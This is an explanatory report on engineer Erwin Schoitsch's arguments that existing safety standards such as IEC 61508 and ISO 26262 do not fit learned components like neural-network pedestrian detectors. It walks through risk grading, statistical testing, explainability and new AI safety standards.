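# Erwin Schoitsch on trust and certification of machine learning in safety-critical systems

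## Who Erwin Schoitsch is and how safety certification works

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian engineer who specialises in dependable computer systems. Most of his work concerns safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and car brakes, whose failure can injure or kill people. Before such a system goes into service, an authorised body often has to state formally that it meets certain requirements. This statement is called a certification, and the methods behind it were developed for hardware and for software that programmers write line by line. In papers from 2018 onwards, Schoitsch has argued that existing procedures do not fit components whose behaviour is learned from data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. He has also argued that the public will accept automated systems only if it trusts them, and that this is an ethical matter as well as a technical one.

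Schoitsch has spent more than 50 years at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and its predecessors, where for decades he developed safety-related systems for industry and research. He formally retired in 2010 but kept working for AIT as a freelancer on large European projects, including AI4CSM, on connected and shared cars, and AIMS5.0, on manufacturing. His main task in these projects is to take results to the committees that write standards and bring the committees' work back to the engineers. In the 1980s he joined the work on IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. In 2023 he was helping to prepare its third edition and also sat on international committees for AI standards. He has also served as ethical advisor to several European and Austrian projects, including one on examining autonomous vehicles, according to the introduction he and Kapitsaki wrote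 for a 2022 issue of the magazine ERCIM News.

Schoitsch helped to build the certification system he criticises, so he knows its standards well. He also earns part of his living from revising them, which gives him a financial interest in the revisions he calls for.

Schoitsch and Amund Skavhaug of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology chair DECSoS, a workshop on dependable embedded systems held alongside SAFECOMP, a yearly conference on computer safety. The workshop began in 2006 and reached its 21st edition in Valencia in September 2026. Its call for papers, SAFECOMP's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2026), covers many themes, including medical devices, farming and functional safety in systems with AI-based elements.

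### Where his views are on record

An online bibliography, *Erwin Schoitsch*, lists at least 52 papers from 1993 to 2024. The best source for Schoitsch's own opinions is his papers for the Interdisciplinary Information Management Talks (IDIMT), a conference series in the Czech Republic. In the title of a 2017 paper, he asked how much "smartness" is tolerable. He followed it with *Smart Systems Everywhere* (2018), *Beyond Smart Systems* (2019), *Towards a Resilient Society* (2020) and *Trustworthy Smart Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (2021). A later keynote paper, *Smart and Autonomous Systems Meeting Sustainability Challenges* (2024), is mainly about sustainability and European sovereignty. In July 2020 he also wrote "Machine Ethics" for ERCIM News to introduce a group of articles by other people.

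These papers are overviews for a mixed audience. They cover topics as varied as climate policy, Japanese plans for a "super-smart society" and attacks on hotel door locks, and they contain no experiments. The 2018 passage calling for new certification procedures is a single paragraph, most of which lists research projects. Much of the rest of the material is other organizations' recommendations. The 2019 paper, for instance, reproduces at length a German ethics commission's rules for automated driving. Schoitsch may not agree with every rule he lists.

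The DECSoS introductions record even less of his opinion. The 2026 programme, SAFECOMP's *Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2026), describes the opening talk as a selective overview of European research projects. One exception is the *Introduction* (2014), in which Schoitsch and Skavhaug wrote that systems that cooperate with each other and with people were creating new challenges for verification and certification. His concern about certification therefore has roots in networked systems as well as in machine learning. *Engineering Secure, Trustworthy, and Ethically Sound AI-Based Computer Systems* (2024), by Ghafourian, Tauber and colleagues, proposes a checklist and a self-assessment tool to guide developers through the standards. Schoitsch is one of its six authors, and the paper does not identify any position as his alone.

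AIT's publication database also lists two talks Schoitsch gave in March 2023. He presented *High Noon in AI Standardization* (2023) to a meeting of functional-safety specialists in Graz on 6 March. Nine days later, he spoke in Vienna on standards for trustworthy AI, under the title *AI all-überall* (2023), "AI everywhere". Neither entry includes a text. "High noon" suggests a showdown, but it is unclear between whom, and a title alone is not evidence of Schoitsch's views.

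Schoitsch also reuses his own text freely. In 2019 he repeated word for word a 2018 passage in which he held that the behaviour of systems with neural networks is hard to predict. One section of the 2021 paper is the ERCIM News article with light cuts. The workshop's 2026 call for papers opened with nearly the same sentences as NTNU's *DECSoS‘16* (2016). This is ordinary practice for keynotes and calls, but it means that a claim's appearance in three of his papers shows only that he has not withdrawn it, and adds no evidence for it. His edits can be more informative. In 2018 he wrote that the question of whether practical laws of robotics could guarantee safe coexistence with humans had no positive answer valid in all foreseeable situations. By 2020 he had softened this to no "definitive" answer.

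### Certification step by step

A simple, conventional automatic emergency brake uses radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. A control unit divides the distance by the speed to get the time left before impact. At 18 metres and 15 metres per second, that is 1.2 seconds. If the time falls below a threshold the engineers have chosen, the car brakes by itself. The relevant standard is ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly.

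The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which the engineers ask what could go wrong with the brake and in which traffic situations. It might come on hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind, or do nothing when a stationary car blocks the lane.

Each hazard then receives a risk grade, the automotive safety integrity level or ASIL, which runs from A to D. The engineers derive it from three scores:

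- severity, from S1 to S3, for how badly people could be hurt
- exposure, from E1 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter
- controllability, from C1 to C3, for how readily the driver or others involved can avoid harm once the hazard occurs, with C3 the hardest to control.

The highest score on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one, and ordinary quality management is enough for anything below A. If the team scores hard braking on the motorway as S3, E4 and C3, the grade is D. If the team decides that most drivers behind could still react in time, controllability becomes C2 and the grade drops to C. The failure to brake may well get a lower grade, because a driver who is watching the road can still press the pedal. These scores are judgements, and two competent teams can disagree about them.

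The engineers write safety requirements from the graded hazards. The top requirement here might be that the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle in its path. They break this down into more specific requirements that they can build. For example, two separate sensors must agree before full braking, and a control unit that detects a fault in itself must switch the function off within a set number of milliseconds and warn the driver. Each requirement gets the same grade as its hazard, and the engineers record which requirement addresses which hazard. They then design the system to meet the requirements. The design might use two processors that run the same calculation, with a separate circuit that blocks the brake command if their results differ.

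The engineers then verify and validate the system. In verification, they check that it meets its specification. They review the code, run tests that exercise every branch of it, and deliberately break components to see whether the fault handling works. In validation, they check on test tracks and public roads that the specification suits real use. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification treats every strong radar echo as an obstacle, a correctly built brake will stop the car for a steel bridge overhead. A companion standard, ISO 21448 of 2022, covers hazards like this one, which occur without anything breaking.

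The team then assembles the safety argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be that hard braking without cause is acceptably rare. The team supports this claim with reasons, and those reasons with test reports, reviews and failure calculations. Anyone who doubts a claim should be able to trace it to the evidence.

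Finally, somebody who did not build the system assesses the case. Under IEC 61508, another person may be enough at the lowest grade, while the highest requires a separate organisation. ISO 26262 is not a law, so a new passenger car in Europe also needs approval from a national authority, and a technical service tests its emergency brake against UN Regulation No. 152. Such an approval applies to a particular version of a product. When the manufacturer changes the software, the engineers have to work out which parts of the safety argument the change affects and redo them.

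### Integrity levels and the two kinds of fault

In many other industries the grade is a safety integrity level, or SIL. IEC 61508 defines four SILs for how dependable a safety function must be. Its second edition, published in 2010, has one set of target figures for functions needed at most once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, and another for functions that act more often or all the time.

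| Level | Rare use: average chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

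There is no official conversion between the SILs and the automotive grades. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year together drive 300 million hours, so the target would allow almost three such failures a year across the fleet.

These numbers apply to random hardware faults, such as a capacitor wearing out or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can tell which unit will fail next, but engineers know from experience roughly how many in a million will, and they can combine these rates into a failure rate for the whole system. If that rate is too high, they can add a second, independent channel.

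Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification, the design or the code. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and will fail when the right conditions arise. Duplicating the hardware does not help, because if a programmer has confused metres with feet, two processors running the same program will produce the same wrong answer. There is also no table of failure rates for such mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods, with stricter rules for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing at higher SILs. This rests on the plausible assumption that careful work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. When a supplier describes its software as suitable for SIL 3, it is mainly describing how people made the software, and nobody has measured a failure rate of one in 10 million hours.

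### Trust and trustworthiness

Certification gives people a reason to trust a system, though they also trust many systems without it. In his 2021 paper, Schoitsch quotes separate definitions of trust and trustworthiness, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder "has confidence that a product ...". Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, defined as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

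A driver whose emergency brake has worked twice may trust it completely, but two successful stops are almost no evidence about a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. The driver would feel just as confident if the manufacturer had skipped every step described above. Conversely, owners may switch off a thoroughly tested brake because it keeps sounding false alarms. In "Machine Ethics", Schoitsch warns against placing too much trust in machines that make decisions, so he does not treat more trust as better in itself.

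The standards Schoitsch quoted have since changed. ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 in 2023 and moved the part that had contained "trust" to a new standard, ISO/IEC 25019. The definition of trustworthiness was provisional when he first used it; in 2020 he credited it to a presentation François Coallier had given for an ISO/IEC advisory group in July 2019. It now appears in a published vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022). DIN, the German standards institute, has also started work on two standards, one for the basic concepts, recorded in its project list as *Trustworthiness* (2024), and one on how the concepts relate to one another, recorded in *Information Technology* (2025).

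The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count, so one of Schoitsch's small edits matters. His 2020 paper lists the advisory group's twelve examples of characteristics that trustworthiness includes, from reliability and safety to privacy and usability. In 2021 he repeats them and adds "societal and ethical properties", apparently on his own account. IEC 61508 gives engineers graded methods for making safety "verifiable", but Schoitsch names no comparable method for the properties he added.

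## Why he says learned components escape the usual safety argument

Schoitsch wrote in *Smart Systems Everywhere* (2018) that autonomous systems have a property new to information technology, which is that they must make decisions from data, using methods such as neural networks. He wrote that predicting the safety, security and resilience of these systems is "not possible today or difficult to prove", and called this a major obstacle to fully autonomous systems without human control.

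In "Machine Ethics" (July 2020), Schoitsch also compared deep learning with older technology. He wrote that algorithms had failed before, but engineers could at least analyse the "predictable and deterministic algorithms" behind the technology. Deep learning, he argued, was neither explainable nor based on fair, unbiased training sets. The last claim is too strong if taken literally, because developers can collect balanced data. It is more defensible if it means that the method doesn't guarantee balanced data.

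The emergency brake can illustrate what this means for a safety argument, though he does not work through the implications himself. In the radar version, the rule for braking is a line of code that a reviewer can read. A tester who has tried the brake at 18 metres has good reason to expect sensible behaviour at 19 metres, because the program follows the same branch.

Suppose the brake uses a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. The developers collect labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels, so no line of code defines a pedestrian. Testing every branch of the program shows very little, because almost every image passes through the same arithmetic. A correct answer for one image is also weak evidence that the network will be right about a slightly different one.

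*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports an expert's account of the two assumptions that fail for learned components. Testers normally assume that a result for one input holds for a class of similar inputs. They also assume that a competent programmer does not make mistakes that look random. With a neural network, testers struggle to identify the classes of similar inputs, and no programmer wrote the decision rule. This argument is better than the one Schoitsch wrote down because it identifies the assumptions that fail.

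The DECSoS introductions add little, since neither separates learned components from other complicated software. Schoitsch and Skavhaug's text for the 2019 workshop (in the Springer proceedings, Romanovsky, Troubitsyna and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, 2019) attributes the new challenges in verification and certification to open, adaptive and partly autonomous systems operating in an unpredictable environment. They also summarise a talk on neural networks in medical devices, noting that internal errors or outside influences can cause wrong inferences. In Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2020), they add "intelligence" and "cognitive decision making" to the sources of difficulty.

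### Deterministic but hard to verify

Schoitsch treats at least five separate claims as one: that learned components are non-deterministic, are opaque, lack a specification, operate in unpredictable surroundings and may rely on biased data. The claim of non-determinism is the weakest, because a network is a fixed series of simple calculations once training ends and the developers freeze the weights. The same input then gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

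In 2018, Schoitsch reported an idea from the semiconductor industry to validate a well-trained network and then put it into silicon, where it would work like a reflex. Directly afterwards, he wrote that existing standards and certification procedures do not fit. His objection therefore cannot be only to systems that keep learning in service.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms call training a "pseudo-chaotic" process, in which slightly different settings or starting weights can produce a very different network. They add that most of these networks often perform about equally well overall. But two networks that both score 99% may fail on different images, so each has to be tested separately.

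A frozen network can also be very hard to verify. Suppose engineers want to prove that small changes in brightness never make a pedestrian disappear from the output. If each pixel can take seven slightly different values, an image of only 100 pixels has more variants than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof must cover all of them, and this problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

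Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), put the practical limit for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern vision network has. They describe an experiment in which an exact method needed hours for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and had not finished after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. "Difficult to prove" therefore fairly describes even a fully deterministic network.

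A network can be opaque even though its developers can print out every weight. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues compare a network to a circuit board in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025). An expert can trace the board, but other people need a simplified description, which becomes harder to keep both understandable and accurate as the board grows.

### Specifications, surroundings and data

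The lack of a specification is a deeper problem, because verification means checking a system against one. In *Dependable AI*, Fraunhofer IESE, a German software institute, notes that developers often cannot completely describe the requirements on an AI system. They tend to use machine learning where they cannot write down the rule. Nobody has a definition of a pedestrian, in pixels, that covers both a child in a carnival costume and a man half hidden by a pushchair. The training examples have to stand in for the definition, and the network generalises from them. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) attribute both the power and the errors of machine learning to this inductive step. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no complete specification either, so the difficulty comes partly from the task.

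Some requirements are precise enough to prove. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, one property Cheng, Diehl and colleagues wanted to guarantee was that a network predicting highway motion could never suggest moving to the right lane when another vehicle was on the right. This rule is easy to state if the inputs are positions and speeds, but if the input is a raw camera image, somebody must first define what a vehicle looks like.

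Unpredictable surroundings also affect conventional systems, such as the radar brake that stops for a steel bridge. The particular weakness of a learned component is that its measured performance depends on the mix of situations in the test. Schweighofer and colleagues give a bound on how much the error rate can change when that mix changes. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the error rate can change by no more than the "total variation distance" between the old mix and the new one, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of situations. If night driving rises from 10% to 30% of all driving and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.2, and the error rate could rise by up to 20 percentage points. This bound is of little use to an engineer who needs failures to be rarer than one in a million.

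Biased data is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem. A detector trained on few images of wheelchair users may miss them more often. Nessler and colleagues reject the popular idea that a representative training set prevents this. They argue that developers must set a target for fair performance and test the finished network against it.

How the testers sample then matters a great deal. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that inspects painted parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the system can score 80% while getting every red part wrong. If the testers take equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means it gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Schoitsch's worry about unfair data is reasonable, but testers can measure this particular defect if they know which groups to look for.

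### What explanations can and cannot show

If opacity were the main obstacle, better explanations should make certification much easier. Fresz and colleagues discussed this idea with 15 people who knew about both certification and AI. Most also knew explainable AI (XAI) well, a field that develops methods to show, for example, which parts of an image most influenced an output. The researchers found the participants through their own networks and interviewed them by video between January and March 2024. All the participants came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts by theme.

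The participants had used explanations successfully to find errors in models, to check during development whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and to understand their data better. They were much more doubtful that explanations could provide assurance that a system is safe. Almost all thought explainability cannot really be measured, or can be measured only through user studies. Some expected it to matter little for certification. Others, especially those who had used it successfully, wanted to include it as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs.

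One reason for doubt is that two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output, and nobody knows which is right. Two participants pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. With XAI, an honest manufacturer could submit a wrong explanation. Another participant, with a background in neuroscience, argued that the only true explanation of an output is the whole calculation, and that anything shorter is a justification after the fact, like the reasons people give for intuitive decisions.

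These are the opinions of a small group from one region, and the study did not measure how well any method works. The researchers argue that more participants with similar knowledge would have added nothing, but people outside their networks might have disagreed more. However, Schweighofer and colleagues reach the same view on the main point from their auditing work. They know of no method that can establish that a model relies on the right features, although current methods can reveal that it relies on a wrong one, such as a watermark in an image.

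An explanation can therefore justify rejecting a pedestrian detector, but it is poor grounds for certifying one. Schoitsch is right that deep learning lacks explainability in any strong sense, but it does not follow that this is what prevents a network from being certified.

### Certifying by statistical test

Medical regulators approve drugs based on randomised trials, sometimes before anyone understands how the drug works. Nessler and colleagues use this comparison to argue that statistical tests should be central to AI certification. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has built an audit method on this idea with university researchers in Linz, and Schweighofer and colleagues describe the method in a September 2025 white paper. This approach is the best answer to Schoitsch's objection because it starts from the premise that nobody can fully explain the network.

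The developers first define the application domain. For the pedestrian detector, they would describe the intended use, perhaps city streets in Austria at up to 50 km/h, and technical conditions such as the camera's type and mounting height. They would also describe how to draw a random situation from this domain, precisely enough for an outsider to repeat it. The definition is in words, which leaves some room for interpretation.

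Next they use a risk analysis to set minimum performance requirements. These should exist early in development, so that nobody can choose a threshold the finished network happens to pass. There may be separate requirements for night-time or for children.

The testers then draw fresh samples at random from the domain. Nessler and colleagues insist that they do so after training, because information about a fixed test set eventually leaks into development. Even careful teams can let training and test data overlap. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a well-known pneumonia-detection model whose developers randomly split 112,120 X-ray images from 30,805 patients. Images of the same patient ended up on both sides of the split, so the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. Performance fell when the developers corrected the split.

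The statistical test starts by assuming that the system is not good enough. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 of 100 samples right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the result is not convincing. If the system gets 188 of 200 right, its accuracy is still 94%, but a system with a true accuracy of 90% would do that well only about 3% of the time. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so the system passes.

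The auditors also examine the data, the training process, the fallback for unfamiliar inputs and the plans for monitoring the system in service. Schweighofer and colleagues call it "an illusion" to think that performance tests alone can settle the risks of an AI system.

A pass holds only for the exact weights that the auditors tested. If the developers retrain the network, they need a new test, and repeated testing raises the chance that an inadequate version passes by luck. If 14 successive versions all fall just short of the requirement, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The white paper therefore proposes rules that limit the total chance of error, such as testing versions in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

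In *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023), TÜV AUSTRIA reported that it had successfully tried its method on industrial, driver-assistance and medical diagnostic systems. This is the company's own account of a service it sells. In 2025 the method was not yet part of an accredited certification scheme.

### How much testing is enough

An accuracy of 94% means an error rate of 6%, which is far higher than the failure rates in safety engineering. The following calculation is this report's illustration, not TÜV Austria's. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say that the rate is probably below one in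 1,000.

The same rule applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To show that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. One car running day and night would take more than 3,400 years, and a thousand cars would take almost three and a half years. A single failure would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

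IEC 61508 sets rates like this only for random hardware faults, so the comparison is illustrative. A network's failure to recognise a pedestrian is closer to a systematic fault, because every car with the same weights will miss the same image. But the standard's methods against systematic faults assume that people write the software line by line, so much more of the evidence for safety has to come from statistical testing here.

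Consecutive camera images are almost identical, so counting images instead of hours does not solve the problem. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30 million in under 12 days, but they amount to far fewer than 30 million independent trials.

Levy and Perl propose a faster route, in which an authority would set the acceptable failure probability and a statistical tool would estimate the actual one from the network's outputs alone. The tool adds small random disturbances to known inputs, records how confident the network is in the wrong answer it rates most likely, and fits a normal curve to the results. On the small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. But Levy and Perl cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft functions, and for probabilities that small, the estimate depends heavily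 on whether the results follow a normal curve. Small disturbances to known images also reveal little about how the network would handle a kind of obstacle that isn't in them.

Engineers can more easily lower the reliability required of the network. Suppose it wrongly reports a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and the car brakes only if the radar agrees. If the radar wrongly agrees in one of 10,000 such cases, the car brakes without cause once in 10 million hours. Testers can check the network's error rate in about 3,000 failure-free hours and the radar's in about 30,000 trials.

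Requiring both sensors to detect a person before the car brakes works only if their errors are independent. A metal sign with a life-sized picture of a person could fool both. The requirement also makes the car more likely to hit a real pedestrian, because it won't brake if either sensor misses them.

### What a verifiable claim would look like

A safety argument for a learned component would have to combine these kinds of evidence, and engineers have worked on this for years. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg's *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) presents a software toolbox for arguing the quality of neural networks in autonomous driving, using Goal Structuring Notation to draw the safety argument as a diagram. AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and each stage produces part of the argument. Schoitsch's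 own workshop included a paper on argument patterns for systems with deep neural networks in 2020, listed in the contents of the volume by Casimiro and colleagues.

The structure of the usual safety argument still applies, although Fraunhofer IKS, in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, finds that the established car standards do not fully cover AI-specific properties such as robustness. Developers lack some of the evidence the argument rests on, above all a complete specification and a reason to trust results for untested inputs. A diagram of the argument can help them find the missing evidence but does not supply it.

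Schoitsch's phrase "not possible today or difficult to prove" allows two different conclusions. The definition he quotes requires trustworthiness to be verifiable, so if nobody can verify a safety property, the system is not trustworthy in that respect, even if it never causes an accident. If verification is only difficult, the system can be trustworthy within the limits of the evidence. For example, a certifier might be able to state with 95% confidence that one version of a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 on dry city streets in daylight. That statement would not cover snow or the version the manufacturer installs the following month.

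## His call to rethink standards and certification

In 2018, Schoitsch wrote that because the behavior of learned components is hard to predict, existing standards and certification procedures "do not fit" and engineers have to "re-think" both. He did not say which clauses fail or propose replacements. He expected European research projects to promote this work, especially AutoDrive, on automated driving, and Productive4.0, on digital manufacturing. That December he gave a talk, listed by AIT as *Standardization towards Autonomous Driving* (2018), in a session on AutoDrive at an ISO 26262 workshop.

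The route from a project to a standard is slow. Schoitsch (2022) described it to his partners in the AI4CSM project in *Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*. Engineers from a project join the committees and bring in their results while a document is still a working draft. Countries then comment and vote, and each has one vote, whether it is China or Luxembourg. The committee has to resolve all the comments, which have sometimes filled more than 500 pages. A typical technical specification takes about three years, and his own longest effort, on IEC 61508, took more than ten. He warned that the main partners would have to continue the work after the project's funding ended. The project's measure of success was participation in at least ten relevant committees and working groups, which does not show whether the participants influenced the text of any standard.

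### Controllability without a driver

Schoitsch's best example is controllability, one of the three scores used to determine an ASIL in the car industry. In 2018 he wrote that it is "no longer meaningful for automated vehicles". He did not give a calculation to support this, though it would be short.

If an emergency brake fails to react to a stationary car, the crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. The situation is common, so exposure is E4. The remaining score, controllability, depends on whether people can still prevent the crash. As a guide, ISO 26262 uses C1 when at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can control the hazard, C2 when at least 90% can, and C3 when fewer can.

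| Who can still brake | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who almost always reacts in time | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| A driver who usually reacts in time | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Nobody | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

All three rows have the same brake and the same fault. Removing the driver raises the grade from B to D, which makes the target for random hardware failures ten times stricter.

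The method assumed from the start that there would be a driver. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) calls this assumption fundamental to the car industry's risk model. David Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, explains that the Vienna Convention, a road-traffic treaty, required a driver in control, which limited how the first edition's writers saw the subject.

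Assessors can keep the method by assuming C3 for every hazard that the driver used to handle and leaving the other two scores as they are. This is cautious, and the grades still separate serious hazards from minor ones. For example, a common fault that can cause only light injuries would get ASIL B even at C3. Manufacturers can also reach ASIL D by combining two sufficiently independent channels, each developed to the requirements for ASIL B.

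Another reason "no longer meaningful" is too broad is that controllability also covers other people on the road. If a car brakes for no reason, the lorry driver behind it has the same chance of reacting in time whether or not a person is driving the car.

Schoitsch's point is stronger for parts that already have a grade. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns against relying on a part's conformity to a standard when autonomy has changed the assumptions behind the assessment. If a manufacturer puts an ASIL B part into a driverless car, the B rating may depend on the car having a driver. Severity and exposure can change too. A robotaxi that never leaves the city centre meets pedestrians far more often than a family car that spends half its time on motorways.

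A conventional emergency brake can respond to a fault by switching itself off and warning the driver, but a driverless car has to keep control until it has stopped somewhere safe. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets rules for this manoeuvre and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities without delay. In December 2022 Schoitsch judged that the regulation covered all the important topics that car manufacturers and standards experts had raised. He had judged an official procedure much less favourably in 2018.

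However, the example has little to do with machine learning. A car that followed only hand-coded rules would also have no driver. Assuming C3 for a learned component sets a stricter requirement but does not provide the evidence needed to meet it.

### The IEC 61508 entry on AI

People often claim that IEC 61508 bans AI at the higher SILs. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, argued that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They pointed to two tables in the software part that list AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. They attributed this to AI's potential to make software harder to understand, predict and test.

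The entry is narrower than this suggests. In the 2010 edition it reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a list of techniques for designing software that copes with faults. It covers AI that predicts or corrects faults while a system is running, which is a different job from detecting pedestrians. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a team may use the technique if it documents its reasons and the assessor agrees.

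Deleting the table entry would not change much, because IEC 61508 offers so little help with AI. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, finds no usable information on AI in the standard. Sovrano and Masetti regard ISO 26262 as the one safety standard that allows AI, because it does not mention AI. Developers who follow it still need evidence that their systems are safe.

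A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, and the changes include a clarification on AI (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition sorts AI software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I software with existing functional safety methods. Class II software needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III software, nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods. According to the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, Part 1 applies to Class I, and to Class II when combined with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope mentions Class III only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs such software. This doesn't settle whether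 the old table entry will stay in the software part, but developers of learned components will at least know which document they are supposed to use.

### Freezing a trained network

In 2018 Schoitsch also presented the first draft of a framework for systems that use machine learning, from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Its process model concentrated on training. He stressed that these were initial considerations, and he wanted later work on safety, security and ethics to start from them. ISO and IEC published the framework in 2022 as ISO/IEC 23053. It gives engineers a common description of these systems and the steps in building them. It does not set a maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector or a method for testing one.

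In the same paper, Schoitsch reported the semiconductor industry's idea of putting a validated network into silicon. This has advantages for certification. The weights cannot drift or change in a careless update, so every chip behaves like the one the assessor examined. Engineers can also analyse the chip for random hardware faults in the usual way. However, under the draft note on hardware in the new IEC 61508, a chip might meet the hardware requirements for SIL 3 even if nobody knew how often its network failed to detect a pedestrian.

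Freezing the network does not show that it can handle new situations. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in familiar situations and one in ten in unfamiliar ones. If 1% of its encounters are unfamiliar, it misses about two pedestrians in 1,000 overall. If electric scooters and new kinds of roadworks raise that share to 3%, the miss rate doubles to about four in 1,000, even though the weights have not changed. If the network is fixed in silicon, the manufacturer may have to replace the chip to correct it.

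Freezing a network does make some difference under European law. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) conclude that these rules cover systems that continue to learn in use, but not those that stop learning before sale. A frozen network that detects hands near a circular saw would therefore fall outside these special rules, even if it had been poorly trained.

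### The documents that followed

By December 2022, Schoitsch was describing the problem more precisely, writing that the methods functional safety engineers accepted could not yet evaluate AI components or provide evidence that they were safe. Developers therefore needed guidance on which types of AI they could use in safety-critical systems and under what circumstances, a more modest demand than rethinking certification as a whole.

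The guidance he had in mind was ISO/IEC TR 5469, then a draft. ISO/IEC (2024) published it on 8 January 2024. It combines the three technology classes with usage levels that describe what the AI is for:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety-related system. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, while at A2 it cannot and might only run uncritical diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI as a tool to develop the system. The function they develop can make automated decisions at B1 but not at B2.
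- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the safety system act more often.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and engineers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect safety.

A network that triggers the emergency brake is at A1. A program that picks music for the passengers should be at D, as long as it can't interfere with the brake's computer.

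The technology class is harder to settle. KAN objects that the class depends only on whether a technology can comply with functional safety standards, not on the technology's features, even though the report exists because those standards do not deal with AI. This is a serious weakness for a pedestrian detector, which belongs in Class II if additional tests can make up for the missing specification and in Class III if they cannot. Experts disagree about whether they can. KAN also notes that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is.

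A technical report cannot contain requirements, so nobody can certify a product against TR 5469. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply those requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. If the work takes much longer, the new IEC 61508 could appear before the document it depends on for Class II.

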